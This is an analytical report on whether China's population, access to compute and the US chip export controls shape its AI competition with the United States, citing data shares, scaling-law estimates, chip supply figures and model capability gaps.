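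This evidence has weaknesses, but it is still much better than a comparison of national totals. The number of products is only a rough measure of innovation, and the program that sorted software into commercial and government products was right only about 72% of the time. The extra effect on commercial software also didn't grow steadily. It was about 1.0 after one year, fell to about 0.5 after 18 months, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and reached 1.9 after three years.

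Facial recognition suits Lee's claim unusually well. The algorithms need huge numbers of faces filmed from different angles, which street cameras record, and private companies have no close substitute for this video. The same algorithm can follow suspects or customers. Lee was right about perception, since Chinese companies became world leaders in facial recognition. They dominated the US government's own test of its accuracy, according to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*.

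But the study measured cameras per resident, so a small prefecture with many cameras counted as data-rich and a huge one with few cameras did not. (Using the total number of cameras instead gave similar results.) The study is therefore evidence for what Sheehan called access, but is little help in judging the effect of population. Ding's comparison of the two countries' databases supports the same conclusion. People often cited a Chinese collection of over one billion facial images, but the FBI could search more than 640 million. That difference is smaller than the difference in population, and seems unlikely to explain the Chinese companies' success on its own.

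### Chinese text and language models

Large language models weakened the claim more, because they need a different kind of data. A shopping app uses data from its own customers, while a language model is trained mainly on text, much of it on the public web, where a company in any country can collect it. Roach (2023) noted that China had assumed abundant data and limited privacy protection would give it a lasting advantage, and that language models, which benefit from the free flow of ideas, upset this assumption.

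Language models were also the breakthrough Lee had considered possible but hard to project. Google researchers had published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017, a year before his book appeared. When his five-year forecast ended in 2023, American companies were clearly ahead in language models. In January 2025, The Wire China reviewed the forecast and called China's promise in generative AI "notably underwhelming". That judgment was soon outdated too, since Chinese models have come much closer to the American ones. But Chinese developers also train on English text, and their progress is not evidence that having more Chinese users helped them.

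Chinese makes up a much smaller share of the web than China's population would suggest. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), it accounted for 1.3% of websites in August 2026, against 49.5% for English. Japanese, the language of a country with less than a tenth of China's population, had 4.9%. Proto Thema (2018) reported W3Techs' figure for Chinese as 1.8% in July 2018, so the share has not grown since Lee's book. Small changes in these numbers deserve some caution, though. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows German falling from 6.0% of websites in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and then recovering, which probably reflects a change in the survey more than a change in the web.

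Chinese has a larger share, about 4.8% of documents, in the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and gives them away. The archive is a common source of training text. The main reason for the difference is that W3Techs counts websites and Common Crawl counts documents. A restaurant's single page and an encyclopedia with a million articles each count as one website, so a language whose text is concentrated on fewer, larger sites has a smaller share of websites than of documents. Multilingual sites complicate the count further. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that they make up 15% of websites and have five languages on average. Documents are the better measure for training a language model, though neither count measures the quality of the text. Both figures are far below the 16% or so of the world's population who speak Chinese as their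 first language.

Much of what people write in Chinese never reaches the open web because they write it inside apps. Tencent and ByteDance, which own WeChat and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), don't share the apps' data with outside developers, according to The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026). The two companies may be able to use some of it for their own models, but the rest of the industry can't. This is the same kind of hoarding as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

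Chinese researchers have complained of a data shortage for some time. *Breaking through “data bottleneck” of AI large models* (Li, Feng and Huang, 2024), a paper in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found China's text collections inadequate in quantity and quality and proposed a national platform to manage them.

Officials have said, more encouragingly, that Chinese text makes up over 60% of the training data in most Chinese models. Outsiders can hardly check this, since developers rarely publish the makeup of their training data. The figure could well be true even if good Chinese text is scarce, because developers choose the share of each language in a training set. They can raise the Chinese share by repeating Chinese documents, rephrasing them with another model, buying books that are not online or leaving out English text.

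In June 2026 China's National Data Administration set out a plan to have quality-checked datasets for training AI ready by 2028. They are meant for robots and self-driving vehicles as well as for factories, farms, hospitals, banks and energy companies. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has urged the authorities to also digitize historical archives, ancient manuscripts and regional dialects. Some rights holders object to the use of their texts. Huaxia Publishing House, for example, printed a warning in a new translation that the book may not be used for AI training.

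The Next Web compares the shortage to the lack of advanced chips as a constraint and says it partly explains why Chinese models trail the best American ones. That is probably an exaggeration, because the article relies on the 1.3% figure, which understates how much Chinese text there is, and because a model can learn programming, mathematics and much general knowledge from English documents. The shortage probably matters most for Chinese law, literature, slang and local facts.

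### What four times the data would be worth

Suppose that data did grow in proportion to population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it would have four times the data. In the scaling law, the error due to limited training data is $B/D^b$, so multiplying the data by four multiplies this error by $4^{-b}$. With the exponent of 0.28 from the original 2022 paper, that gives

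$$4^{-0.28} \approx 0.68$$

A country with four times its rival's data would thus still have 68% of its rival's data-limited error, or 60% with the corrected exponent of about 0.37. Even Lee's tenfold advantage would leave between 43% and 52%. These exponents come from text, so the calculation is only an illustration for data about shoppers or drivers, where diminishing returns are also common.

The improvement would still be worth having. For a model like Chinchilla, four times the text would reduce the loss by about 0.03, which is roughly the gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. But training a model of the same size on that text would take four times the compute, and using that compute to train a larger model on about twice the original amount of text would reduce the loss slightly more. A competitor with more compute could therefore easily match a fourfold advantage in data.

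### Why India did not gain the same lead

India now has more people than China, so if population gave a data advantage, India should have one too. Yet its companies have not gained a lead in AI comparable to China's, and its languages are even scarcer online than Chinese. Bengali is used on about 0.1% of websites in the W3Techs survey, and Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, is not on the list. Indonesian, the language of another very populous country, is used on 1.2%. Many educated Indians write in English, so these figures understate how much text India produces, but their English text is as useful to American companies as to Indian ones.

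A likely reason is who collects the data. Lee mentioned in passing that the record of what people do on their phones "belongs to the application". China's market was hard for foreign internet companies to enter or stay in (Google withdrew in 2010), and domestic companies came to run the main apps. Indians mostly use American platforms for search, video and messaging, so their activity adds to the foreign user numbers that Sheehan credited to the United States. India's draft e-commerce policy was an attempt to change this.

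Lee never relied on population alone. He also credited China's engineers, its fiercely competitive entrepreneurs and its government's support. India's case doesn't refute that fuller argument, but it suggests that these other factors mattered a great deal.

The claim that a larger population gives a data advantage is outdated as a general claim about AI. It was a fair though one-sided reading of the evidence in 2018, when most commercial AI learned a single task from user records, and it fitted facial recognition well. Since then, the most capable systems have come to depend on data that has little to do with how many people live in the developer's country.

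### Factories, robots, vehicles and users

The claim is still open for data that nobody can download. A robot that assembles motors has to learn from recordings of physical work, and few suitable ones are on the internet. A self-driving car benefits from records of real traffic, especially of rare and dangerous situations. Lee described in 2018 how this might favor China. A country that allows such machines onto the market sooner collects data sooner, uses it to improve them and can then sell more of them. He still gave the United States an even chance, because it was ahead in the technology.

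Beijing is acting on this idea. USCC's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes how the central government rewards local governments for using data and encourages them to experiment. The dataset plan of June 2026 extends the effort to factories, vehicles and robots. These policies show what the government expects to be valuable, but the datasets are not due until 2028, so it is too early to judge their quality. Asking who first has clean, labelled data for a particular application, as CSET did in 2020, would test the plan better than counting terabytes.

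The facial recognition study offers some indirect support, because it showed that data collected from the physical world at public expense can help companies build commercial products. It is uncertain whether the result carries over to robots. A face looks much the same to any camera, but movements recorded on one robot arm may not suit another with different joints and sensors. Sheehan also pointed out in 2019 that AI systems can generate their own practice data in simulation, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. Go's exact rules make it far easier to simulate than a busy street or a piece of cloth, but each improvement in simulation makes real recordings less of an advantage.

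An advantage in machine data depends on how many machines are at work and whether their owners share the recordings. China installs more industrial robots than any other country because it has so much manufacturing. India, which has more people, installs far fewer.

Companies can also train AI models on data from the people who use their products. A chatbot company, for example, can see what people ask for, when they rephrase a question and which answers they reject. More users should help, with diminishing returns, but they can live anywhere. Most of Facebook's users already lived outside the United States in 2019, and the Chinese company ByteDance has since found a worldwide audience with TikTok.

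## The claim that compute is the bottleneck

In 2020, when many policymakers were still comparing countries' stocks of data, Ben Buchanan argued in *The AI Triad* that governments overvalued data and that compute gave them the best point of leverage. He put it more bluntly in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, republished by Majalla as *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, writing that without fast enough processors, progress in AI "grinds to a halt". By 2023 this had become the usual view in Washington. CSET's *How important is compute to the future of AI* described a "predominant narrative" in which compute is the key bottleneck on progress and therefore a convenient lever for policymakers.

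The technical question of whether compute limits AI progress is separate from whether one government can use compute as leverage against another, because an input can be a bottleneck and still be hard to control.

### Where the claim came from

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) started the discussion by estimating that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. Most of the growth therefore came from developers paying for more chips and running them for longer. OpenAI called compute a key component of progress, but its evidence was only that compute and abilities had risen together.

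In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation had won "by a large margin". His explanation is that researchers usually work as if the available compute were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of chess or language into the system. This helps for a while, but in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more compute becomes available, and a general method that can use it overtakes the handcrafted one.

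People often quote Sutton's argument to support the bottleneck claim, though his argument relies on compute becoming ever cheaper and more plentiful. The two ideas are compatible because, if the best methods can always use more compute, developers will want more of it however fast the price falls.

Buchanan turned this into an argument about national power. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose training took the equivalent of 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a whole day, or about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. He wrote that its huge collection of text and its algorithm got most of the attention, but that both would have been useless without that much computing power. This is true, but the computing power would also have been useless without the text. Anyone who calls one of several necessary inputs the bottleneck has to show that it is the one in short supply.

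### What a bottleneck is

Economists have a simple way to express this. Suppose that research output $Y$ depends on compute $K$ and research labor $L$:

$$Y = \left(0.5K^{r} + 0.5L^{r}\right)^{1/r}$$

The number $r$ describes how well labor and compute can replace each other. A company that starts with one unit of each has an output of 1. It might then multiply its labor by ten without adding compute, either by hiring or by having AI systems do the work of researchers.

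| | $r = -1$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output after ten times the labor | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Gain from then doubling compute | 83% | 21% |
| Gain from then doubling labor again | 5% | 73% |
| Output with unlimited labor | 2 | Unlimited |

With $r = -1$, compute is a bottleneck. Even an infinite number of researchers could only double the original output, because they would be waiting for machines to run their experiments on. With $r = 0.5$, researchers can make up for the missing machines, for instance by planning experiments more carefully, so output keeps rising as more researchers are added.

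Economists usually convert $r$ into the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-r)$, which is 0.5 in the first column and 2 in the second. Inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The formula treats both inputs alike, so complementarity alone does not make compute the bottleneck. A company with $r = -1$, ten units of compute and one unit of labor would be short of researchers.

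### Estimates from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure this elasticity at leading AI companies. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems that did AI research could improve themselves rapidly without more chips. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

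Nobody can observe research output directly, so they inferred the elasticity from how companies reacted to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose its inputs so that

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = c + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p}$$

where $w$ is the wage, $p$ is the price of compute and $c$ is a constant. If compute gets cheaper relative to staff and companies switch to it heavily, $\sigma$ is large. The price of compute did fall steeply, companies did switch, and the estimate came out at 2.58. With the equal weights used above, ten times the labor would then raise research output about 4.6-fold on the same hardware.

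The second version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. This number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant that allows for learning from smaller tests. As models grow, each experiment needs more compute. Whitfill and Wu found that the cost per experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies had not shifted spending toward staff. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that additional researchers add nothing without more experiments.

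So the same 27 observations imply either that compute is easy to replace or that it is irreplaceable, depending on how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones. A remark by Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, favors the conclusion that compute is irreplaceable. He said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the line between substitutes and complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

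Later work separates compute by use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, training and inference as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labor and data. Inference matters because an AI system that does research also needs compute to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only how far AI can replace human researchers, and leaves shortages of training and experimental compute to future research.

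### What has driven progress so far

Another test of the claim is how much of AI's past improvement came from more compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP. That is over 300 times as much as GPT-3 took. The growth is slower than in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, where compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year.

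Meanwhile, developers have learned to do more with the same compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how fast the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* provided early evidence of it. The paper found, for example, that the transformer beat a translation program from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute.

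The estimates vary with the measure of ability. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) measured how accurately 231 models predicted text, and found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the literature and gave a best guess that also covers the newer training methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

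The last column of the table is a rough calculation of how much of the combined yearly gain would come from compute if training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Share of the gain from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 61% |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 56% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 47% |
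| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 41% |

Compute thus accounts for roughly half of the progress, but this estimate is very uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI has an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, which would put compute's share anywhere between 29% and 70%.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Dividing progress into a part from compute and a part from algorithms assumes that the two are independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIT FutureTech, tested this assumption. It started from the 2024 estimate, which implied that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the innovations responsible.

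Researchers removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Removing any one of them usually less than doubled the compute needed. Together, the tested improvements made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of neural network that was standard for text before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for innovations the researchers could not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100 times.

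The size of the training run explained most of the gap. In experiments with transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to typical training runs of 2023, the combined gain from all the innovations was 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

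If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of clever ideas is the delayed benefit of a few ideas that need a lot of compute to be useful. A developer with few chips can read about the transformer like anyone else but gains less from it. Limits on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, partly because researchers could not tell which ideas work at scale.

The result needs confirmation at larger scales. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better training data and the methods behind reasoning models. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains a large part of the recent gains, and observes that models improved over roughly 2025 without much growth in training compute. That is the best evidence against a strict version of the bottleneck claim. Some of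 those gains still required compute in other ways, since reasoning models use much more of it for each answer.

### The survey of AI researchers

In *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), a CSET survey of more than four hundred AI researchers, more respondents named talent than compute as important to the success of their projects, as the first thing they would spend extra money on, and as a limit on which projects they took up. They also abandoned project ideas for lack of data more often than for lack of compute.

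Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, which was surprising because many people assumed that universities were badly short of compute. In a later paper on the same survey, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues put the number of participants at more than 500 and confirmed that concerns about talent and data came first. Researchers who already used a lot of compute were the exception: they worried more about not having enough and more often made it their top budget priority.

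The survey ran in June and July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT (CSET, *Compute Survey 2022*). Its respondents worked across AI, and most did not build large language models. Musser (2023), the survey's lead author, warned in *The Hill* against designing policy around "a few important but anomalous language models". That was sound advice about AI research as a whole, but those models later became the center of the industry and of most AI policy. The heavy compute users who were an exception in 2022 are a better guide to today's leading companies than the average respondent.

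The companies' budgets suggest the same. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Compute accounted for more than half of total spending at the companies for which Epoch AI could break it down (Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai).

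Yet the same companies compete fiercely for researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how the richest laboratories pay enormous sums for the best ones and poach them from one another. Even junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. At that rate, Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter would pay about 28,000 of them for a year.

High spending on compute doesn't prove that researchers are unimportant. If the two are complements, a company buying tens of billions of dollars of compute has good reason to pay very large sums for the few people who know how to use it well. The competition over researchers' pay and the chip orders may have the same cause. But researchers inside these companies now have to compete for compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's most intense internal conversations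 were about how to allocate it.

### The shortage behind the shortage

Compute is made from many inputs, and the scarcest of them has changed several times. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data quickly. Advanced packaging joins them into one unit. The finished chip needs a data center with electricity. A chip can't compute anything without memory or power, so these inputs are close to perfect complements.

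CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) traces how the bottleneck moved from advanced packaging in 2023 to mostly electricity for data centers in 2024 and 2025, then back to the production of chips and memory by early 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and that it was chips again. In March the company's chief operating officer said it was memory.

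The shortage of logic dies comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips. For years, AI companies could get more dies by outbidding smartphone makers for space on its production lines. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies. The room to get more dies this way shrank quickly as use of TSMC's lines for the most advanced AI chips rose from about 70% of capacity in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of the year. A new factory takes two to four years to build.

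Memory is scarce for similar reasons, and the shortage is worse because manufacturers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, just as demand from AI took off. They had lost money on earlier booms that ended in overproduction. High-bandwidth memory also takes three to four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less for phones and computers. Some memory prices rose by over 600% in 2025. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reported in November that tight memory supplies had sharply raised the prices of graphics processors, with little prospect of relief. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three main manufacturers, has said the shortage could last until 2030.

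In July, Chuang (2026) argued in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is* that the slogan should be retired. Chuang's point is better seen as a refinement of the slogan, since memory is part of what provides compute. The refinement matters in practice, because a government that subsidizes factories for logic dies will get no additional AI chips if the shortage is in memory.

Electricity is still a constraint. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the total capacity of AI data centers in late 2025 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern at that time. New data centers, power plants and transmission lines also need permits, which a company can't buy. The constraints also affect one another. A company that expects to lack power orders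 fewer chips, so manufacturers have less reason to expand, and chips run short once the power arrives. Buchanan, who had by then served in the Biden White House, argued in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, that America's lead in compute would evaporate unless the country built more energy capacity.

Money seems to be less of a limit for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops the leading companies.

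The supply of compute has grown, but demand has grown faster. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and that capacity for running AI agents, which depends more on memory and on the connections between chips, had grown 4.6-fold. Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google doubled in one quarter, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit of computing capacity. The clearest sign that demand has outpaced supply is that by early 2026, renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, although older chips normally get cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more in total on a resource as it becomes cheaper to use.

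### Who is short of compute, and for what

The claim has held for developers of frontier models. They need compute for training, experiments and serving customers, and using more for one leaves less for the others. When demand for its models surged in March 2026, Anthropic tightened customers' usage limits at peak hours. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* shows that a large part of the world's AI compute is still outside these companies. Any one of them can therefore increase its compute faster than the total supply grows for a while by outbidding others, but they can't all do so for long.

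Companies with less compute can partly make up for it by copying published methods or training on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that this could cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage at the frontier. The savings can be far greater for a narrow task, such as solving mathematics problems, so a company that needs only one such ability may not be short of compute.

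In 2022 most academics did not feel particularly limited by compute, but research that requires large models has since become harder for them to do. For fiscal year 2026, Congress approved $30 million for the national program that gives American researchers access to computing. CNAS found that companies were investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar of that funding. For the many researchers who work with small models or specialized data, people and data are probably still harder to find than chips.

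The claim that compute is the bottleneck is therefore right about building and running the most capable general models, and the evidence for it is stronger in 2026 than it was when Buchanan wrote. It was wrong about AI research as a whole in 2022, and CSET was right to conclude that compute is no "all-purpose lever" for promoting progress. It would be more accurate to say that compute limits work on frontier models, while people and data limit most other work.

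Compute could become the bottleneck in more cases as AI systems take over more of the research. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the resulting speedup as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Any company with enough chips to run these systems would then have plenty of research labor. If experiments on large models are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, those companies would fall in the first column of the table, with more researchers than they have computing power to support.

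## The claim that China cannot keep up without advanced chips

If compute limits how capable the best AI models can be, a country that controls the supply of chips should be able to keep a rival behind by refusing to sell them. The United States has acted on this reasoning since October 2022, when it first imposed export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. It was in a good position to do so, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the United States and a few allies make the machines needed to produce them.

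The conclusion depends on several more premises. The controls must leave China with much less compute than it would otherwise have, which they won't do if its companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make good ones themselves. The shortage must affect the few projects that build China's best models, and it may not, because even a country with few chips can give most of them to one company. Those projects must be unable to make up for missing chips with better methods, whether their own or someone else's. And the resulting delay must be long enough to serve the purpose of the controls.

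### What the controls are for

Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, has pointed out that American policymakers never agreed on what the controls were for, so there is no agreed measure of whether they have worked. The Commerce Department justified the first rules mainly by China's military modernization and human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the whole series of rules as an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop and deploy frontier models for military and civilian purposes.

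These aims call for different evidence. If the aim is to slow China's best developers, the right measure is the capability lag, which is how many months ago the leader reached the follower's current level. If the aim is to limit how widely China can use AI, total compute matters more. Neither figure is much use for assessing the Chinese army, which needs few chips compared with a large AI company and has high priority for whatever chips the country has.

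### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections and almost the same computing performance. The Commerce Department closed this loophole a year later by dropping the connection threshold. It also extended the license requirements for chipmaking equipment to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but is still good for inference because its memory is fast. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts legal deliveries of Nvidia chips to China in 2024 at roughly one million,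 most of them H800s and H20s.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the world market for advanced chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule capped most countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

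US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. Washington required licenses for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, after which Beijing restricted H20 imports. In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. In January 2026, US officials began reviewing such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default, with conditions such as third-party testing in the United States (listed in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by early March, when it reportedly stopped to wait for Beijing's import approvals. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described deliveries as highly uncertain.

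Until late 2026, Chinese companies could also generally rent advanced chips in data centers outside China. A rule that took effect on November 19 now requires a license to supply chips to any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each, and a small fraction of what it takes to train a frontier model. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia,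 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is US-owned.

China always had some advanced chips from 2022 to 2026, so events in those years can show what happens when a country has fewer and worse chips than its rival, but not what happens without any advanced chips.

### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. A Huawei AI data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

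The controls don't account for the whole difference. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Without the controls, Chinese companies would surely have bought more chips, but they probably could not have afforded as many as American companies bought.

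Smuggling has made up for some of the shortage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated its extent in two ways. The first takes the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted by the end of 2025, and scales that total up on the assumption that most smuggling goes undetected. In the largest alleged case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each sells.

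Combining the two gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the AI compute in China. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be illegal. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, which is similar to Epoch AI's figure for that year. There is separate evidence in trade statistics, where China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

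ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's compute, including capacity that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by estimating what China's AI workloads require. The second estimate involved a lot of guesswork, so the close agreement may be luck.

China's own production is growing, but from a very low level. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best one has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

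The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei still depends partly on stockpiled South Korean memory and smuggled supplies. With Chinese memory alone, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips would still be weaker. Controls on manufacturing equipment are a large part of why they are weaker. Huawei's manufacturer cannot buy the most advanced machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer does.

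A country can build one good model even if its total supply of advanced chips is small. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can give a few high-priority projects enough compute, and that the shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them. American chips are also divided among many owners. According to the AI Futures Project, Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. OpenAI therefore has about five to ten times as much as DeepSeek, which is similar to the United States' lead over China, but Beijing could narrow DeepSeek's gap by pooling chips.

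### How far behind China's models are

Estimates of the lag come from Epoch AI, from CAISI (2026), which is the US government's center for testing AI models, and from Stanford University's AI Index. Others compare open-weight with closed models, whatever country they come from. These include Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and the work of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

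| Source | Period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and best US models, many benchmarks combined | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford's AI Index | Early 2026 | Best Chinese and best US models, users' votes | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and best public US models, partly on unpublished tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average |
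| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Best open-weight and best public closed models, many benchmarks combined | 93 days |

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the last three rows also give some evidence about China. But some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and some open-weight models are American. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

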